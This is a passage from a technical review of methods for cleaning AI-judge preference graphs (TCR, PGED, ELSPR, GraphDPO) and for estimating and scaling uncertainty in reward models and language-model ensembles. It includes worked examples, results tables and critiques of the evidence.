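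$$C\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(q^+-q^-)$$

The final rule therefore needs no gradients. Ignoring constants, a pair with utilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a margin of −1 scores 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.15. A pair with utilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and a margin of 2 scores 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.04, because the model already orders it correctly. The assumption of equal norms is doubtful for texts of different lengths.

Jin and colleagues report an average gain of 13.1% in ROUGE-1 over the best baselines on four writing tasks, although the scores in their results table imply about 11%. Most of the gain comes from the utility difference. Adding the factor $\sigma(-m)$ improved ROUGE-1 by less than 1% on three tasks and by 5% on news headlines. Using ROUGE both to select pairs and to evaluate the results favours the method. On book reviews, the method scored lower than ordinary DPO on METEOR, a different measure of similarity to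 the user's text.

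## Preference graphs built with AI judges, 2024 to 2026, and how far they scale

A comparison graph can reveal a bad label only if its comparisons overlap, and human labels are usually too expensive to spend on overlapping pairs. AI judges are cheap enough to compare every pair of responses to a prompt, which gives each prompt its own small, complete graph. Comparing $K$ responses takes $K(K-1)/2$ judgments, so four responses need 6 and eight need 28. With eight responses, every judgment belongs to six triangles, and the other two judgments in each triangle can contradict it.

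The judge makes each comparison separately, so the judgments can form cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, with four responses per prompt. GPT-5.2 produced at least one cycle on 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2%.

The share of preference graphs that contain a cycle depends heavily on the number of responses compared, because ten responses form 120 triangles while four form only 4. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten responses per problem and found cycles in 64% of the graphs for a coding benchmark and 38% of those for a mathematics benchmark. All ten responses came from one model, so many comparisons were probably near ties.

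### Topological Consensus Rewards on five responses

Liu and colleagues developed Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR) to remove cycles before the judgments influence training. In their example with five responses, nine of the ten judgments fit the order A, B, C, D, E, but the tenth puts E above B.

TCR first builds the graph, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison and no arrow for a tie. It then orders the responses by moving any that loses to none of the remaining ones to the front and any that beats none of them to the back. If there is no such response, TCR takes the remaining one with the most wins minus losses.

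A beats everything, so it goes first. Each of the other four has at least one win and one loss against the rest. B beats C and D and loses to E, so its wins minus losses among these four come to +1. C also has +1, while D and E have −1. If TCR takes B next, C, D and E follow in that order. The only arrow that points backward is then the one from E to B, so TCR deletes it and keeps the other nine. The reward for each response is its wins minus its losses in the remaining graph.

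| Response | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses | TCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| E | 1 | 3 | −2 | −3 |

Removing one judgment breaks the ties between B and C and between D and E. A reinforcement learning method such as GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.63, 0.41, 0, −0.82 and −1.22. Training makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

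The result depends on how the program breaks the tie between B and C. If it takes C before B, the remaining three responses form a cycle, and TCR deletes two judgments instead of one. Depending on the next choice, both deleted judgments can be correct, and the wrong judgment stays.

The method works because wrong judgments tend to be part of more cycles. The arrow from E to B belongs to two cyclic triangles, and no other arrow belongs to more than one. Liu and colleagues simulated graphs of 8 to 12 responses in which each judgment had an independent 10 to 30% chance of being wrong. On average, 85.2% of the judgments that TCR removed were errors, compared with 20.1% of all judgments. The share was 76.3% for graphs of eight responses, the smallest they simulated. Elsewhere, their paper gives the share as 50 to 70%.

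### Training with TCR

To test the rewards, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 user prompts, using Qwen3-32B as the AI judge. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. The error bars are standard deviations over five training runs.

| Source of the rewards | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Win rate within the group | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
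| Delete a random judgment from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reverse a random judgment in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR has the highest average, but its lead over HodgeRank is less than half a standard deviation. With five runs per method, its 1.3-point lead over plain win rates is also uncertain.

HodgeRank, the least-squares method from 2008, provides a rough check on how much of these differences is chance. In a complete graph with one judgment per pair and scores that sum to zero, its equation for response $i$ becomes

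$$\sum_{j}(s_i - s_j) = K s_i = \text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i$$

HodgeRank's scores are therefore wins minus losses, divided by $K$. GRPO rescales the rewards, so training with HodgeRank or win rates should give the same result, except where they count ties differently. Most of the 0.9-point gap between them in the table is probably due to chance, and the gap is more than twice TCR's lead over HodgeRank.

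When a graph has no cycle, TCR also deletes nothing and gives the same rewards as wins minus losses. With the judge and instructions from this experiment, four responses to a RewardBench 2 prompt formed a cycle 6.7% of the time. If the training prompts were similar, TCR changed the rewards for only a small share of them, though the share would be larger with more responses per prompt.

The evidence is stronger on WritingBench, where TCR scored 8.56 ± 0.05 and win rates scored 8.44 ± 0.04, a gap too large to attribute to variation between runs. But TCR had no advantage in a second experiment with Qwen3-8B and a different reinforcement learning method, where it scored 8.37 and win rates scored 8.39.

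### Merging the graphs of several judges

Hu and colleagues developed Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED), which merges the judgments of several judges into one graph and weights each arrow by the number of judgments in its favour. PGED orders the responses with a weighted version of TCR's greedy procedure and deletes the arrows that point backward in that order. It then ranks each response by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows.

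In the main test, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question and the judges chose one. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks of coding, mathematics and general assistance.

| Method of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge | 53.07 |
| Qwen2-72B, with cycles removed | 55.02 |
| Majority vote of three small judges | 53.73 |
| Merged graph of the three, with cycles kept | 54.87 |
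| PGED with the three small judges | 56.98 |

Together, the three small judges, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, did better than the 72-billion-parameter judge. Removing cycles from the merged graph added 2.1 points. An earlier version of the work, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reported 56.05 for the full method and the same figures for the alternatives in the table, which would make the gain from removing cycles 1.2 points. Neither version gives error bars for these scores.

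Hu and colleagues also used PGED to select training data. It chose the best of eight responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and they trained Llama-2-7B to imitate those responses. The trained model beat the original in 52 to 66% of comparisons on four benchmarks. Choosing the longest response, which requires no judge, gave win rates only 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points lower.

PGED comes with a proof that it recovers the true order with high probability if each judge errs independently and is right more often than not. For ten responses with a strict order, which form 45 pairs, the theorem bounds the chance of failure by

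$$90\,e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}$$

where $N$ is the number of judges and $\epsilon$ is 0.5 minus their error rate. If each judge is wrong 30% of the time, the bound falls below 5% only with 375 judges. With three judges it is about 85, which guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because AI judges share biases.

### Cleaning the training data of a judge

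Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, used graphs to filter the training data for a smaller judge model. They collected answers from 14 language models and had Qwen2.5-Max compare each pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts conflicted, they recorded a tie as two arrows in opposite directions in the graph.

ELSPR finds groups of answers in which a path of arrows leads from each answer to every other. Within each group, it ranks the answers by their number of wins, counting a tie as a win for both. It keeps only the original judgments that match this ranking, which left about 80% of the data.

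Yu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter judge on the full data and another on the filtered data. Filtering reduced the share of answers in inconsistent groups from 64.28% to 50.50%. Deleting a random 20% of the data had little effect, so the improvement did not come from having less data. Agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

Part of the improvement may not require a graph. When swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict, ELSPR always discards at least one of the two judgments, since no ranking can agree with both. A developer could find those pairs by comparing the two verdicts. An experiment that removed only these pairs would show how much the graph adds.

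The 64.28% is not comparable with TCR's cycle rates because Yu and colleagues count answers instead of prompts and treat some patterns of ties as inconsistent. For example, a judge may prefer A to B but rate C as tied with both. This is normal if C's quality lies between the other two and both gaps are small. ELSPR counts all three answers as inconsistent, while TCR leaves out the ties and finds no cycle.

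### Training on the graph itself

TCR and PGED reduce a graph to a set of rewards or a ranking. GraphDPO, from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, puts the graph into the DPO loss. It starts from a graph that already has no cycles and in which the responses form layers. If $s_i$ is the DPO score of response $i$, meaning $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio from the DPO margin, the loss for that response is

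$$\ell_i = -s_i + \log\Big(e^{s_i} + \sum_{j\,:\,i \text{ beats } j} e^{s_j}\Big)$$

Suppose program A passes all its tests, B and C pass half, and D passes none. The loss compares A with B, C and D together, and compares B and C with D only. B and C are tied, so no term ranks one above the other. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the ordinary DPO loss. The sums for higher layers reuse those for lower ones, so the computation for this step grows in proportion to the number of responses instead of the number of pairs.

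The experiments used two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters and eight responses per prompt. Preferences came from correct answers or software tests. The error bars are standard deviations over several runs.

| Method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | APPS (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst response only | 87.05 ± 0.78 | 82.70 ± 0.42 | 68.35 ± 1.06 |
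| Best other method on each test | 91.29 ± 0.11 | 85.40 ± 0.28 | 68.96 ± 0.51 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 ± 0.33 | 87.40 ± 0.20 | 72.93 ± 0.72 |

These gains are well outside the error bars, but they provide little evidence about uncertain labels. On the mathematics tests, every answer is either right or wrong, so the graph has at most two layers. On APPS, where a program can pass some tests and fail others, the graphs for 17.8% of prompts had three or more layers. Preferences based on test results also can't form cycles.

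GraphDPO could use uncertainty estimates, though it does not produce them. Its formula allows a weight between 0 and 1 on each arrow, so a doubtful comparison could count for less. Liu and colleagues propose this for noisy preferences but have not tested it.

### Induced Bayesian networks

A reward model learns about a response partly from comparisons and partly from its similarity to other responses. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes both in one graph, called an induced Bayesian network. Its nodes are all possible responses to a prompt. Some edges represent human comparisons. Others connect responses, such as two paraphrases of one answer, whose scores tend to move together because of what the model learned before preference tuning.

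Each edge has a variance, which measures how uncertain one score remains when the other is known. The variances along a path add up. Suppose nobody has compared responses Y and Z, but Y resembles A, Z resembles B, and someone has compared A with B. If each resemblance has a variance of 0.5 and the comparison has a variance of 3.3, the path from Y to Z has a variance of 4.3. Qiu and colleagues define the inference distance between two responses as the variance of the path with the lowest variance between them. A better pretrained model would reduce the variance of the resemblance edges, and more labels would add comparison edges.

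This distance is cruder than effective resistance, which combines evidence from every path. If ten people compare A with B instead of one, the effective resistance between A and B falls tenfold, but the variance of the best single path stays the same. The theory also assumes that labels record how much better one response is than another, which most preference datasets don't record.

To estimate the average distance, Qiu and colleagues divide the responses into $M$ groups of similar ones. A typical path moves within a group along resemblance edges and jumps between groups along comparisons. With $n$ comparisons, the average distance is at most on the order of

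$$\log_{n/M} M \;\times\; \big(1 + F(M)\big)$$

The logarithm is roughly the number of jumps, and $F(M)$ is the average distance within a group. With 20,000 comparisons, the number of jumps is about 1.2 for 200 groups and 2.3 for 1,000 groups. Responses within smaller groups are more alike, but fewer comparisons connect each group to the others. The best bound comes from the number of groups that balances these two effects.

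#### Tree-structured data

Qiu and colleagues used the theory to compare two ways of generating responses. The usual way is to generate each one independently. The other is to generate a tree of responses that share a beginning and then branch, so a comparison is often between two continuations of the same text.

The tree's predicted advantage over independent responses depends on the task. If responses are very diverse and resemblance edges have substantial variance, the tree reduces the bound on uncertainty by a factor of up to about $\log n/\log\log n$, which is 4.3 for 20,000 comparisons. The theory leaves out constants, so this figure does not predict the size of a real improvement. If responses are just as diverse but resemblance edges have almost no variance, independent responses have the lower bound. In the remaining cases the bounds are the same. These are all upper bounds, so a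 lower one does not prove that the actual uncertainty is lower.

Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 20,000 pairs of each kind for each of three tasks. They trained a reward model on each dataset and used it to tune a 7-billion-parameter language model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the models tuned with tree-structured data won 74% of comparisons for conversation, 63% for mathematics and 58% for summaries of dialogues, an average of 65%. Because GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, these win rates are not independent evidence. But accuracy on the mathematics problems also rose, from 43% to 51%.

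The experiments do not show that the tree worked for the theory's reason. Pairs that share a beginning may also be easier to judge, since the judge can focus on the part that differs.

#### An analysis, not an estimator

Developers cannot currently use an induced Bayesian network to find uncertain pairs for a real reward model. To draw the resemblance edges, they would have to know how strongly the scores of any two responses depend on each other across all the reward functions the pretrained model could learn. Qiu and colleagues say experiments might reveal this structure, but they treat finding it as outside the scope of their paper. They do not compute an inference distance for any actual pair, and their experiments test only the advice to use trees.

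An ensemble of reward models could roughly estimate which scores move together. But the spread of its margins already measures the uncertainty of a pair, so a developer would have little reason to build the network too. For a linear head on fixed embeddings, the Gaussian approximation already combines comparisons and similarity in one matrix that a computer can invert.

### The cost for 62,000 prompts

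Consider a dataset with 62,000 prompts. The amount of judging depends on whether the graph stays within prompts or links all of them.

| | Eight responses per prompt, compared within each prompt | Two responses per prompt, all compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 496,000 | 124,000 |
| Judgments | 1.7 million | 7.7 billion |
| Time at 100 judgments per second | 4.8 hours | 2.4 years |
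| Memory for the Laplacian | 32 MB | 123 GB |

The figures in the middle column assume 28 judgments per prompt. Judging each pair in both orders, to check for position bias, doubles the total to about 3.5 million judgments. The graph has 62,000 separate components, one per prompt, so its Laplacian needs only one 8 × 8 block for each.

Comparing every pair of the 124,000 responses would take about 7.7 billion judgments. Nearly every entry of the Laplacian would then be nonzero, and its 15.4 billion entries would take up 123 GB at eight bytes each. A large server can hold this matrix, so the number of judgments is the tighter limit. A sparser graph would need only about 1.5 million judgments by the $N\log N$ estimate, but most of them would compare answers to different prompts, which causes the problems described earlier.

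Score differences remain quite uncertain even with eight responses per prompt. If the responses are evenly matched and the judgments independent, the effective resistance between any two is 2/(8 × 0.25) = 1, so the standard error of their score difference is 1, compared with 2 from a single direct comparison. The 95% interval is therefore about ±2, too wide to distinguish a tie from a margin of 1. A graph this small can expose some gross errors but gives imprecise estimates for close pairs.

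The greedy method removes cycles from a graph of up to eight responses in under a millisecond, while the judge typically needs 1 to 10 seconds to compare the responses. Finding the smallest set of judgments whose removal eliminates every cycle is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on all large graphs. For a single graph of 124,000 responses, a developer would have to accept an approximate answer. But eight responses have only 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can check them all. An exact search would also avoid TCR's problem with ties in the five-response example, where only one of the 120 orders leaves a single backward arrow.

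### Why a graph over the network's weights is harder still

The nodes of a probabilistic graph could also be the reward model's weights, with edges joining weights whose uncertainties depend on each other. Such a graph would directly describe what the model has learned, and in principle it could give a variance for any pair of responses.

Although each comparison involves only two responses, it connects almost every pair of weights in the model's graph, leaving no sparse structure to exploit. This happens because each label adds roughly $p(1-p)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^{\top}$ to the Hessian, and the margin $m$ depends on nearly every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, storing an entry for each of the about 32 quintillion pairs would take 128 exabytes at four bytes per entry.

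Storing the pairs would not be enough, because the weights do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer with 4,096 such units can therefore be arranged in 4,096! ways, a number with about 13,000 digits, that all fit the labels equally well. A Gaussian describes the distribution around only one of these arrangements.

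Practical methods avoid the problem by treating most of the network as known. The Gaussian approximation models uncertainty only in the last layer, and PreferenceEKF models it only along 200 directions in the space of weights. Both omit some of the uncertainty that a full graph would represent.

### Are cycles really errors?

TCR, PGED and ELSPR all assume that cycles come from mistakes. That may not be true of every cycle, and many mistakes don't create cycles at all.

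A judge that always prefers the longer response ranks responses consistently, so its preference graphs have no cycles, no matter how often the longer response is worse. Liu and colleagues accept this limit and present TCR only as a filter for random errors.

Their own figures suggest that most errors are not random in this way. With the instructions used for training, Qwen3-32B chose the correct response in 85.7% of comparisons on RewardBench 2, an error rate of 14.3%. If errors were independent at that rate, about 34% of graphs with four responses would contain a cycle, or somewhat fewer because of ties. Half that error rate would still produce cycles in about 19%. The observed rate of cycles was 6.7%, which is what independent errors in only 2 to 3% of comparisons would produce. Errors may be concentrated on hard prompts, which could explain some of the difference, but many of the judge's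 mistakes must be consistent with each other.

A low cycle rate does not show that a judge is accurate. When Liu and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt, its cycle rate fell from 6.7% to 2.3%, but its accuracy also fell, to 76.8%.

#### Several orderings in one model

Cycles can also arise when a judge applies more than one standard. Suppose a judge picks one of three rankings at random for each comparison: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. Two thirds of the time it will prefer A to B, and it will prefer B to C and C to A equally often. Merging three judges that each use one of these rankings, as PGED would, produces the same cycle. Deleting one of the arrows amounts to choosing one standard over the others.

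*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this explanation on seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models repeatedly compared pairs from a set of 50 items. The tasks were to judge which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

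If a model had a single ordering with independent noise, its preference for A over C would be at least as strong as its preferences for A over B and for B over C. Choosing A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 70% of the time would violate this rule, even though the preferences form no cycle. In nearly all combinations of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations than a single noisy ordering could explain. Holding the wording and the order of the items fixed did not remove the violations.

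They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and therefore its own ordering, and tested it on held-out pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted the choices at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives and small or absent for the jokes and cities. Some language models needed only one ordering. For the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five.

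A model's several orderings may reflect error rather than several legitimate values. Half-lives have correct answers, so when a model's orderings of them disagree, at least one must be wrong. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They also note that correlated noise could look like a mixture of orderings, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models. None of the tasks involved judging chatbot responses, so it is still unknown how many of the cycles in preference data arise this way.

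Repeating the judgments can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a judge has one ordering of three responses and picks the better response in each pair 80% of the time. A single round of judgments forms a cycle 16% of the time, and taking the majority of five judgments per pair reduces this to about 5%. For the judge with three rankings, taking the majority raises the rate from 33% to 50%, because the majority preferences form a cycle. A cycle that persists when the judgments are repeated therefore points to several standards or a stable confusion, and a developer should not treat any one of its labels as a random error. For 62,000 prompts with eight responses each, five judgments per pair would total 8.7 million.

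## Side-by-side tests and scaling measurements in 2026

Most papers on uncertainty in reward models test a single method and score it in their own way, which makes their results hard to compare. In February 2026, *RewardUQ* tested four methods on the same data. In November, a study of language models measured how disagreement within an ensemble changes with model size.

### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

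A reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. A single label can't show whether a predicted probability of 0.70 was right, so researchers measure calibration by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average prediction with how often those predictions came true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. Suppose 200 predictions average 0.70 and come true 75% of the time, while 100 predictions average 0.90 and come true 80% of the time. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is (200 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.10)/300, or 0.067.

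*RewardUQ* counts every pair twice, once in each order, since a 0.70 chance for one response is also a 0.30 chance for the other. A model that gives every pair a probability of 0.50 then has an ECE of zero, even though it never predicts which response is better. The paper also measures the calibration of intervals by how far their lower bounds lie above the observed frequencies, a test that very wide intervals always pass. If the lower bounds in a group average 0.80 and the responses win 75% of the time, the error is 0.05.

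To penalise needless caution, the researchers call a prediction confident if the intervals for the two scores don't overlap. Let $T$ be the number of right predictions and $F$ the number of wrong ones, and let $CT$ and $CF$ be the number of each that are confident. Their ranking score is

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T+\alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F+\alpha T}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. With $\alpha = 1$, it divides the counts of confident right and confident wrong predictions by the total number of pairs, so accuracy matters more. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.2$ as a compromise. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical models, each tested on 110 pairs.

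| Model | Confident, right | Unsure, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, wrong | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Bold | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Always confident | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Inaccurate | 40 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The cautious model's score at 0.2 is 40/(100 + 2) − 2/(10 + 20), or 0.33. The always-confident model gets twice that score without estimating uncertainty. The inaccurate model does nearly as well, although it is right on only 44% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

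The ranking score is therefore a poor guide by itself. When choosing training settings, the researchers first required an ECE below 0.05 and an interval error below 0.01. The interval error is half the ECE for a model whose intervals have no width, so the always-confident model would pass only with an ECE below 0.02, and the inaccurate model would almost certainly fail.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, aim instead for intervals that contain the true reward at a chosen rate, such as 90%, and are otherwise as narrow as possible. They hold back some rated responses and widen the intervals until enough of them contain the ratings. The 90% is an average, so the intervals could contain the true reward for 100% of responses in one group, made up of four fifths of the total, and for only 50% of the rest. This rate also holds only for new responses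 that resemble those held back. The method needs additional data because ordinary preference pairs have no ratings to check the intervals against.

### Four methods on the same data

*RewardUQ* compares two ensembles, dropout and the Gaussian approximation for a linear head.

| Method | Set-up | Does the original network change? |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 two-layer heads | no |
| LoRA adapters | 8 adapters of rank 16 | yes, through added weights |
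| Dropout | 20 random masks on a model tuned with DPO | yes |
| Gaussian approximation | one linear head | no |

The researchers started either from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. LoRA adapters and dropout need more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained each method on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork's public preference data (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference mixture (273,000). They used RewardBench for the final test.

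The Gaussian approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small heads did better after training on UltraFeedback.

The starting model had a large effect on the two methods that leave the network unchanged. They did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout with general Qwen3 models, but improved greatly with Skywork models. A head on a frozen network can only reweight the features that the network already computes, and a general language model is not specifically trained to compute features that separate good responses from bad ones. The researchers note that most earlier projects started from general models, so a better starting model might have improved those projects' results.

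That advantage also reflects the Skywork models' earlier training on about 420 times as many pairs as UltraFeedback contains. The Gaussian approximation leaves this training out of its uncertainty estimate, so the intervals will not widen to reflect any bias the network learned from the Skywork pairs.

Larger models had better ranking scores, but the gains shrank with size. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. As models grew, the share of confident right answers rose faster than the share of confident wrong answers fell. The ECE typically stayed below 0.10 and the interval error below 0.04. The main exception was the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose interval error rose sharply. The smallest models mostly gave probabilities near 0.50 and were slightly overconfident when they gave more extreme ones.

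The paper publishes its ranking scores only as charts. Some of the differences between methods may come from the width of the intervals, which extend two standard deviations either side of the mean for the small heads and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Gaussian approximation. A different multiple would move pairs between the confident and unsure columns. The overlap rule can also count a pair as unsure when every member prefers the same response, as in the earlier example with three reward models.

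### Does the uncertainty help train better models?

*RewardUQ* leaves this question open. The researchers did no downstream training because the details of reinforcement learning or DPO could have obscured differences between the uncertainty estimates. They also acknowledge that their ranking score may not reflect every aspect of practical usefulness.

An overlapping group at ETH Zurich did run downstream tests, though with only one kind of estimate. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble of small heads on a frozen network to decide which responses to compare. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two, and an AI judge labelled the pair. The researchers trained a reward model on the labelled pairs and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table gives the gains over the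 starting model, which averaged 0.506 on four language benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Widest interval for the preference probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Highest upper bound on the preference probability | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
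| Always a large and a small Qwen3 model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for language models and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse language model than choosing pairs at random, but the two methods produced equally good reward models.

The shape of the logistic function partly explains this result. Suppose the plausible margins range from 1 below the estimate to 1 above it. If the estimate is 0, the probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73, an interval 0.46 wide. If the estimate is 3, the probability lies between 0.88 and 0.98, an interval 0.10 wide. Choosing the pair with the widest interval therefore favours near ties, even when the scores of both pairs are equally uncertain.

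Choosing the highest upper bound instead favours pairs in which one response might be much better than the other. This rule worked well for both kinds of model and needed judgments of only two responses per prompt instead of 30. Melikidze and colleagues did not test a rule that picks the largest predicted gap and ignores uncertainty, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

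### Visible and invisible uncertainty

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) asked how much of a model's error an ensemble can reveal. They studied next-token prediction, in which a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token.

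Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Call this floor $E$. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of the ensemble's members and $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their combined prediction. The avoidable loss of a typical member then splits into two parts:

$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

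The visible part, which the paper calls the spread, is how much the loss falls when the members are combined. The invisible part includes every error the members share, such as missing a pattern that no model of their size can learn.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5. To combine the predictions, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. If the first token comes next, the models' average loss is 0.40 and the combined prediction's loss is 0.29. If the second comes next, the losses are 1.50 and 1.39. The spread, which is the difference between these two losses, is 0.11 in both cases, so it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. If both models had given the first token a probability of 0.9 when the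 true probability was 0.5, the spread would have been zero and would not have revealed any of the error.

For a well-calibrated model, the avoidable loss equals its epistemic uncertainty, measured as the information in the context that the model fails to use. The researchers checked calibration by trying to correct the probabilities of 45 public models. The corrections reduced the loss by less than 0.34%, so calibration error was apparently small.

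### How disagreement changes with size

The study used 72 comparisons between public models and a family of small models that predict one character at a time. In every family, the spread fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{spread} \propto N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.08 \text{ to } 0.20$$

At $\gamma = 0.15$, a model ten times as large has $10^{-0.15} = 0.71$ times the spread, a fall of 29%. The fall is 17% at the low end of the range for $\gamma$ and 37% at the high end. In the character models, more training data changed the spread little after an early phase. The decline is slow partly because disagreement lasts longest on tokens that are hard to predict.

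The invisible loss fell faster, with exponents of 0.17 to 0.33, so the visible share grew. The table shows the smallest and largest ensembles in three families whose members differ only in their random seeds. Losses are per byte of text, and the spreads are corrected for the small number of members.

| Family | Parameters | Average loss | Spread | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.915 | 0.047 | 8.1% |
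| Pythia | 405 million | 0.588 | 0.030 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide, web text | 7 million | 1.064 | 0.038 | 5.3% |
| DataDecide, web text | 1.3 billion | 0.510 | 0.021 | 11.8% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.665 | 0.031 | 9.3% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.016 | 14.4% |

The larger Delphi models have 48% less spread than the smaller ones but 66% less avoidable loss. Even so, the spread of the 9.7-billion-parameter ensemble accounts for only about a seventh of the avoidable loss.

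These shares depend on the floor, which nobody knows. The table uses 0.334, the lowest loss that any tested model achieved, which gives the highest shares. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate a range of 0.260 to 0.334. At 0.260, Delphi's visible share would rise with model size only from 7.6% to 8.7%. With a floor of zero, it would fall from 4.6% to 3.6%. As a separate check, the researchers used a stronger model's predictions in place of the truth, and the visible share again grew with size in all five families. The exponents for the spread don't depend on the floor.

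Rosso, Rossi and colleagues had already reported power laws for uncertainty estimates in vision and language models in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025). Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that those laws describe only the observable part of the uncertainty. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) avoids the problem of not knowing the lowest achievable loss by using images whose true label probabilities are known exactly. Epistemic error in that study kept falling as the dataset grew, even after the total loss had levelled off.

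Spread also helped identify the individual contexts in which models were most wrong. For the largest ensembles in four public families, it explained 27 to 54% of the variation in the models' error relative to a stronger model, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained 10 to 27%. For the character models, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

Although the visible share is growing, most ensembles still predicted worse than one larger model with the same total number of parameters. If the trends continue, a pair of Pythia models would overtake a single model of twice the size only when each had between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion parameters.

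### Ensembles with shared training

Training several language models from scratch is expensive, so developers often train one model most of the way and then continue it in several versions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement this costs. They branched their character models at different points and compared each pair with two models trained separately from the start. If $f$ is the fraction of training that the pair shares, the share of the spread lost is approximately

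$$0.857\, f^{\,0.445}$$

Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread, and branching with a tenth of training left loses about 82%. The formula can't hold all the way to the end of training, because models that branch there are identical and have no spread.

LoRA adapters reduced the spread further. When the researchers branched models after 62.5% of training and continued to update every weight, most pairs kept 25 to 38% of the spread of independent models. Pairs of LoRA adapters branched at the same point kept only 9 to 18%. Raising the rank of the adapters did not consistently increase the spread. The adapters also used a different optimiser and learning rate, so their limited number of weights may not be the only cause.

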